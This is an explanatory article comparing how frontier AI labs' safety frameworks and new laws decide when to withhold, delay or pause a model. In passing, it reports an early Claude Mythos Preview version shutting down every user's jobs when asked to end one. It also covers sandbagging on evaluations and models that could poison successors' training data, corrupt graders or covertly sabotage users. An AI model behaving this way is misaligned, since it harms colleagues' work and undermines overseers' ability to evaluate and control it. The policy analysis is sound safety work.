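# When a frontier AI lab would pause or withhold a model it judges too risky, and how that compares with staying in the race

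## What it means to withhold, delay or pause a model

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI in China. Any of these companies may conclude that a model it has built, or is about to build, is too dangerous to treat as an ordinary product. It can then keep the model from the public, delay its launch, stop training, or carry on because its rivals will. The questions are when a lab would stop and whether stopping is better than continuing.

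When a lab would pause a model, and how that compares with staying in the race, both depend on what the lab would stop. Public discussion often blurs this. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing down. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. ABC News, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), reported that it had delayed training its next model. A lab can pause release without delaying training, or the reverse, and the two guard against different harms.

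### The stages of a model's life

A large AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of an artificial neural network act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so someone can steal a model by copying its files.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the model enormous amounts of this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing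 until they are satisfied with the results. At a frontier lab, the tests cover dangerous abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping to make a biological weapon, and how the model behaves when it works with little supervision.

A lab's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. This internal deployment, which includes using the model to build the next one, typically lasts weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI may have used it for longer. A model often has more freedom inside the lab than outside it. It may work on the company's own code and training systems, and some employees use "helpful-only" versions that lack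 the usual safety filters.

A lab may next make a restricted release, giving the finished model only to vetted users. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays, normally through a website or a programming interface. The lab still controls the weights, so it can watch for abuse, tighten the filters or take the model offline. One model can be at both stages at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available to a small number of trusted partners.

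Some labs go further and publish the weights for anyone to download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a lab can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release of an open one. Once the weights are public, the lab can no longer monitor use or cut off an abuser, people can remove the safeguards by training the model further, and a correction helps only where users choose to install it. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and alter that the risk of misuse lies mostly with well-resourced groups. Even so, a lab that plans to publish weights has to make any decision to hold the model back before it does so.

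### What each decision prevents

A lab withholds a model when it finishes the model but doesn't make it generally available. It can restrict the release, delay the launch until a later date, or cancel the launch and withhold the model indefinitely. A lab pauses when it stops training or developing more capable models for a time, so stopping a release alone doesn't count as a pause.

Labs make the same distinction in their safety frameworks, the published policies that describe which dangers they test for and how they will respond. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of these. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six contained both. Several labs have revised their policies since.

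| Decision | Stage | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting a training run | Before pre-training | Every danger from that model | Dangers from models the lab already has |
| Halting a run | Pre-training or post-training | Further growth in the model's abilities | Theft of the partly trained weights |
| Keeping a finished model from internal use | Before internal deployment | Misuse by staff, harmful conduct in the lab's systems, help with a successor | Theft of the stored weights |
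| Restricting a release | After testing | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by vetted users, theft, all internal dangers |
| Delaying a release | Before launch | Misuse by customers until the new date | Theft and all internal dangers |
| Cancelling a release | Before launch | Misuse by customers of that model | Theft and all internal dangers |

Not starting a training run prevents the most harm, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. Halting training, as OpenAI did in 2026, keeps a model from becoming more capable but leaves the existing weights in place. A lab can end misuse by customers by taking the model offline, and misuse by employees by ending internal use. But as long as the lab keeps the weights, they could be stolen, even if it never trains or runs the model again, a risk the evaluation organisation METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before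 public deployment* (2025).

Withholding a model may make theft slightly less likely. Delaney and colleagues think that a model used only internally is no easier to steal than one sold to the public, and possibly harder. But they also expect that a wider gap between the models labs use and those they sell would make the unreleased ones more attractive to thieves. A lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous therefore still needs to guard the weights at least as well as if it had released the model.

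The other large gap is that a lab can use a withheld model to build its successor. The lab still benefits from the model's work on code, training data and experiments, while everyone else goes without. Any fault that testers missed may spread to the successor. Delaney and colleagues describe how a model could poison the next generation's training data or corrupt the automated graders that score it, with effects that compound and are hard to detect. Anthropic now has a limit aimed only at this stage. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), reported that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow. The delay gives staff two more weeks to find problems but still allows the practice.

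### Misuse and misaligned behaviour

Two kinds of danger can prompt a lab to hold back a model. Misuse is harm that a person intends and the model helps cause, such as a break-in at a hospital's computer network. Misaligned behaviour is the model acting against its developers' intentions, whether or not anyone wanted harm. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong.

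Different measures work against each risk. Misuse requires a person with access, so a lab can reduce it without withholding the model entirely, by limiting who can use the model or what it will do for them. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* that filters on Fable 5 pass dangerous requests to a weaker model and leave more than 95 percent of sessions unaffected.

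Filters on customers' requests do much less about misaligned behaviour, which requires only a running model with tools and permissions, and labs have plenty of those internally. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 largely because of what others might do with its hacking skills, but early versions had already caused trouble in internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a researcher asked one of them to end a single test job, and it shut down every user's similar jobs as well, despite warnings to be careful. A 24-hour review before wide internal use did not catch the most worrying conduct, which emerged only afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

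Misaligned behaviour need not involve a secret aim. Anthropic was fairly confident that its model had been trying to finish assigned tasks by unacceptable means. That is a less alarming explanation than a hidden plan, but the damage to a colleague's work is the same, and it grows with the model's abilities and access. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

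The two dangers can also overlap. A thief who takes the weights can remove the safeguards against misuse, and Tse and colleagues note that even well-meant further training can accidentally weaken a model's safe behaviour. Usually, though, one can tell which danger a lab has in mind, and that is a good guide to which decision would address it.

### Three invented cases

A lab might finish a model, discover that it can attack power grids, and announce that it will never go on sale, then put it to work the same week writing code for the next model. That lab has withheld a model but has not paused. It is still in the race and may well reach the next model sooner, because it has a powerful research tool that its rivals lack. The public is safer from misuse of the withheld model, but the risks of theft and of misaligned behaviour inside the company are about the same as before.

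A lab that stops all work on more capable models but keeps selling its current one has paused without withholding anything. Customers can misuse the current model as easily as before. While the pause lasts, it keeps the lab from developing models with new abilities that it has no adequate safeguards for. Continued sales also make the pause easier to afford.

In delaying its next model, Anthropic partly resembles this second lab. The company moved the start of pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that its current models remain available. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the gap between American labs is seldom longer than a few months,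 and Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to twelve months. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently does not regard the delay as a pause in that sense.

Whether Anthropic's slowdown counts as a pause under the definition used here depends on what else the company is doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent capability gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, so a lab that postpones pre-training while improving its existing models in those ways has paused only in part. Anthropic's slowdown may go beyond the single run. Rojas reported that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work, including reinforcement learning and pre-training, to projects such as alignment.

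The third lab has a finished model but too few chips to serve it to customers. It postpones the launch by two months and says it needs the time for safety work. This is a delay, and it prevents misuse by customers for those two months, whatever the motive. But because the lab couldn't have served the model anyway, the delay is poor evidence of what it would do if safety cost it money.

Labs commonly limit a model for commercial reasons, and sometimes they say so openly. The Decoder reported that Anthropic would require usage credits for Fable 5 from 23 June 2026 and return it to ordinary subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Delaney and colleagues foresee a reason that is less comfortable to admit, which is that a lab may keep back a model that speeds up AI research so as not to help its competitors. Such a lab could talk about safety and even be partly sincere.

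One way to judge a lab's claim that it delayed a model for safety is to look at what it changed during the delay. If it feared misuse, it should have added safeguards or narrowed access before the launch. If it feared misaligned behaviour, it should also have restricted internal use, because a model too likely to misbehave for customers to use should not have unrestricted access to the company's code. If the lab launches as soon as new chips arrive, without changing the model or its safeguards, the delay looks commercial. Outsiders can usually see the launch and the public safeguards, but very little of the internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs report on internal use, partly in public and partly to regulators, which would give outsiders a way to check whether a lab's internal precautions match the danger it describes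 in public.

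## Stopping at a fixed danger threshold

A lab can say in advance what finding would make it stop, usually through an "if-then commitment" that if a model can do X, the lab will stop unless protection Y is in place. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists this among nine practices for AI companies. A lab sets its thresholds before it reaches them, commits to countermeasures at each one, and prepares to "pause development or deployment" if the countermeasures are missing.

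The promise concerns absolute risk, the chance that a model causes serious harm, regardless of the harm other models would cause. If a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, the lab needs safeguards even if a rival already sells the same help. Labs achieve this partly by comparing the model with an old baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. If the baseline included rivals' newest models, it would rise with every release, and a dangerous model could be judged harmless because others were equally dangerous.

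### From threat to decision

OpenAI's rule for biological weapons is an example of a fixed danger threshold. The company first chooses which dangers to track. It tracks a danger only if the model could plausibly lead to severe harm, staff can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be both new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

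Next it sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must have stronger protection. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the lower threshold if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat.

Staff then test the model and try to draw out the most it can do, since attackers will try too. Google DeepMind aims to give its models suitable tools and extra computing power in these tests. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to be reached before the danger threshold, because a model can improve between full assessments.

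If the model has crossed the threshold, the lab checks whether its safeguards meet the requirement. It might check how often testers can trick the model into answering a forbidden question, and how hard the weights would be to steal. The danger that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk. If the lab finds this risk acceptable, it proceeds. Otherwise it pauses, though most frameworks require it to delay only the release.

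### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first prominent example. Anthropic (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training bigger models, delay releasing them, or both, whenever it could build them but could not follow the safety procedures for their level.

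Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 15 October 2024, set two standards for the third safety level. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of the model's weights, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard covers misuse by customers. Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who gets access, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring for subtler abuse, and a system for finding and closing new ways around the filters.

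Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into a lower one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI systems.

By version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic had added several intermediate steps to its promise to stop. If it could not install the required safeguards at once, it could use temporary measures that gave similar assurance. If those fell short, it would replace the deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. If a model still in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause that training until the security was in place. These steps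 were more practical than the 2023 promise, but they also gave the company more ways to avoid stopping. Version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme on 24 February 2026.

### What the other labs promise

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a threat with no ready precedent.

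In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

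OpenAI can continue training a model it rates High under tighter security. It must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, and for cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls, even though such a model would be used mostly inside the company.

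When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. This clause requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards but contains no test of whether they work. OpenAI separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so writing a standard down should not be enough to restart. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models when it adopted the rule. OpenAI had to specify them when it concluded, in its *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

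Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Since April 2026, the company has also used lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

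Google DeepMind has no clause that explicitly tells it to halt training. For models that people could misuse, deployment safeguards are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For AI research, they are also required for high-risk internal use, but not for development. Training might have to wait if the weights were poorly protected, since the company says that further development requires adequate security. But the company can accept less security than it recommends, for instance if its security matches what others apply to similar models. That exception, and a similar one for release, mean the company can consider marginal risk under a rule otherwise based on absolute risk.

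Meta has weakened its wording on stopping. In version 1.1 of its earlier framework, Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Meta removed those words from version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The critical row of the framework's table now reads "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels".

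The change is smaller than it looks, because Meta still says it will continue with a critical model only once tested safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta has also broadened its criteria for risk. The old thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while a model can now count as high, or in some cases critical, if it could "substantially contribute" to one. However, Meta promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a phrase that a lab could use to justify weaker protection if it found adequate protection too expensive.

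xAI has the broadest rule and the least detail. In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) says it will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It refers to risk tiers when it describes this decision but does not set them out there. Six months earlier, xAI (2025) had described its framework as outlining quantitative thresholds.

| Lab and threshold | Trigger | Action required | Who decides | What must wait |
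|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Significant increase in an existing route to severe harm | Security controls; safeguards in biology and cybersecurity | Company leaders, on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and under a board committee's oversight | Release; for cybersecurity, also large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | New kind of severe threat | Specify Critical-level safeguards | The same | Further development |
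| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Ability to cause severe harm if unprotected | Adequate security; a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable | "Appropriate governance function" | Release; for AI research, also high-risk internal use |
| Meta, High | Release could contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Reduce risk to moderate or lower | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Release |
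| Meta, Critical | Development could contribute substantially, or release could uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent | Reduce risk to moderate or lower | The same | Development and release |
| xAI | Risk judged unacceptable | Make the risk acceptable | xAI, through internal governance | Development, release or use |

OpenAI has the clearest instruction to stop training, but it applies only at the higher of its two thresholds. A lab following Google DeepMind's rules could keep training a model it considered too dangerous to sell, as long as it guarded the weights.

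### Deciding whether a model has crossed

All of these rules depend on showing that a model has crossed a danger threshold, which is hard to do. Labs cannot let a novice build a biological weapon to test whether a model would help, so they use substitutes such as exams, simulated attacks and expert judgement. These are much better at showing that a weak model is safe than at showing that a strong one is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that a model that fails certain tests has probably not crossed the threshold, but that passing them does not prove it has. Because better tools or prompts may bring out more ability later, OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt as a minimum.

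A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If this happens, OpenAI plans either to find a way to bring out the hidden ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

When it is unclear whether a model crosses a danger threshold, the outcome depends on whether the lab must show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. Anthropic required evidence of safety when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. OpenAI followed the same principle in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where its trigger for action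 was that it "cannot rule out" the dangerous ability.

Anthropic could take a precautionary approach in 2025 without delaying its launch because the safeguards were ready. The same approach would be much harder to follow if the required safeguards did not exist and doubt alone meant stopping work for months. A lab in that position has a strong reason to keep testing until it can justify saying that the model has not crossed the threshold.

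The question came up for AI research with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force. The relevant threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had largely saturated the company's automated tests for this, so the judgement relied heavily on the opinions of staff who used it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said in the same statement that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like.

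If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. It instead published a sabotage risk report on the danger that the model might covertly work against its users. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that a model's safety would not depend only on the judgment of whether it had crossed the threshold.

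This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, and it made the ruling matter less. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections, so crossing the threshold would mainly have meant writing a document, and Anthropic wrote a similar one anyway. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how the company would rule if the answer could stop a training run. It does show that a threshold can stop being a clear line well before a model obviously crosses it, because an entry-level researcher does many different things, and a model may be superhuman at some and unreliable at others.

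### Objections to the rule

Critics complain that the thresholds are vague, and reasonable people could indeed disagree about whether help is "meaningful" or a contribution "substantial". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

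Precise numbers would settle some of these arguments, but they can be hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin, under which its tests were supposed to give warning before a sixfold increase in scale carried a model over a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that in one field it had not designed its tests to establish that margin, and that nobody could yet make such predictions with confidence.

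Other thresholds can be measured only when it is late to act. OpenAI's test of a fivefold speed-up requires several months of faster progress, so the company pairs it with an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first threshold for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result. By then the company has already had the benefits and risks of using the model. The alert thresholds are meant to give earlier warning. A precise threshold is useful for holding a lab to account afterwards, but a vaguer one that staff can apply earlier may prevent more harm.

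The more serious complaint is that each company judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the people who decide are usually also responsible for the model's commercial success. OpenAI's leaders can reject its safety group's advice. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer, who has to approve deployments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower thresholds but calls the governance section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

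Labs can reply that outsiders lack the access and knowledge to make these decisions quickly, and that internal checks do find faults. In the review of its first year, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy. It judged the risk minimal in each case. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but they were small, and admitting them does not show that a lab would admit to crossing a threshold that would require it to withhold a product. Review by outsiders with access to the tests would be better evidence, and the company could still make the final decision.

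The lab can also rewrite the rule. After missing the three-month deadline for testing, Anthropic extended it to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, it changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may well have been right that almost no company could stop such insiders, but changing a standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion.

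Labs have good reason to revise their rules, because the early ones were guesses about models that did not yet exist. A lab bound to its 2023 text would now be guarding against some of the wrong things. Some revisions have also strengthened the rules. Google DeepMind has added lower thresholds, and Meta has added loss of control to the dangers it covers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework and covered risks during training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of that framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building.

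OpenAI's later statements suggest that the revision could be stricter. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A lab would then need a reason to continue, instead of continuing by default until it had a reason to stop. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

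Judging a change to a lab's rules requires knowing when the lab made it and whether it loosened or tightened the requirements. If a lab loosens a requirement just before a model would trigger it, the change defeats the purpose of deciding in advance, even if the new rule is better. One remedy would be to apply each change only to models whose training has not yet begun.

### What the law makes binding

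Two sets of rules now back these promises. The first is California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they must also disclose the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before deploying a new or substantially changed model.

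The statute requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not set a capability threshold or order developers to stop. A lab's promise to halt can become enforceable once the lab puts it in that framework. The lab can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

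California's rules are weaker for models that stay inside the company. Under the definitions published by Counsel Stack, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the disclosures due before deployment do not apply to purely internal use. Large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). This requirement does not give the state power to stop the use.

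A lab's legal duties may also depend on which commitments it files. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own practices, including those that go beyond the law. The legal document sets a lower bar for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and its third tier for cyberattacks closely matches the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of Critical. But its explicit response to excessive risk is that OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. Only the *Preparedness Framework* includes the instruction to halt development. California's duty to follow a published framework therefore seems to cover OpenAI's promise not to release a dangerous model more clearly than its promise to stop building one.

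The second set of rules, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, goes further on paper. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. xAI uses almost the same words in its own framework. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample text for an imaginary lab, shows how a company can build a policy around the Code's steps of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them.

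The Code covers development as well as release, so a signatory that found the risk of a training run unacceptable would have to reduce it before continuing. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the EU's AI Act, which the Code helps companies comply with, binds companies whether or not they sign. Under the Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, and can fine it for refusing. While a model is still in training, though, the decision to stop depends mainly on the lab's own criteria for acceptable risk, which the Code requires signatories to define and justify.

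## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Under a fixed threshold, a lab that cannot make a dangerous model safe has to stop, even if its rivals carry on. Anthropic gave up that rule on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the promise to stop with promises that apply only when its competitors are in a certain position, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has revised the policy four times since, and its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current when the company updated the page on 2 December 2026.

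| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; drops the promise to stop whatever rivals do; adds public safety goals and regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
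| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a Risk Report |

### Two ways of counting the danger

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what rivals' models would cause anyway, and it can be far smaller than the absolute risk. Suppose labs A and B have similar models, and either model alone would create a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. With both in use, the chance is 5 percent, because most people who would misuse one could just as easily misuse the other. A's model has an absolute risk of 4 percent, but its marginal risk is only 1 percentage point if B's model is already in use.

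So the managers of A and B can each truthfully say that withdrawing their own model would do little good. If both act on this, the danger stays at 5 percent. Each lab has counted 1 point of that against itself, leaving 3 points that neither has counted. Judging by absolute risk avoids this problem, but if A withdraws and B doesn't, A gives up its product and much of its influence to reduce the danger from 5 percent to 4.

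Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

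Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports, because A's withdrawal in the example still lowers the danger slightly. For Anthropic's claim to be true there, A's presence would have to make B's model safer by more than 1 point, perhaps through safety research that B copies or laws that A helps to pass. Anthropic does not estimate this effect in the policy. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

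Anthropic's old promise also had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 made this exception the normal case, and it no longer requires a rival to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards first.

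For each dangerous ability, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it will keep the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in 2025, or use better ones, and expects these to meet the industry standard.

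The lists differ much more for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that using or stealing the model would not make even people backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about SL4, a level defined by the think tank RAND and meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, full logs of critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal searches for ways around its filters. A lab could do all of this and a hostile state could still steal its weights. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

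### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must do | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; delay development and deployment as needed | When it can make the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
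| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection; delay development and deployment as needed | When it has caught up, or can no longer vouch for all of them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | When it has matched it |

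Both duties to delay cover development as well as release, so they could require a lab to pause development. In this respect they go further than Google DeepMind's rules.

These commitments are much harder to trigger, however. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, doubt about the model's abilities was enough to require more protection. Doubt about rivals has the opposite effect in Appendix A, where Anthropic has a duty to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close or "strong evidence" that everyone who is close is careful. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgement.

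Labs also hide information needed for this judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed forecasts about its future models from what METR could publish. The company said it made its redactions to withhold details that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable precaution for a company in a race, but it means a rival with its own version of Appendix A could not use those forecasts to work out how close Anthropic was. Anthropic presumably has the same difficulty with its rivals.

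A court is also unlikely to settle the matter. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so it would probably not be fined for misjudging its lead.

### What counts as highly capable

The duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen, or break into most of the world's power grids, would not trigger either duty unless it also crossed that threshold. Hacking does not have its own row in Anthropic's table of dangerous abilities. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview voluntarily, largely because of its hacking skills.

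The restriction has some logic, because Anthropic is concerned that AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger very quickly. But it leaves a large gap, since Appendix A does not oblige a lab with a clear lead to wait if its model is dangerous only as a weapon, even though that lead gives it the best opportunity to do so.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

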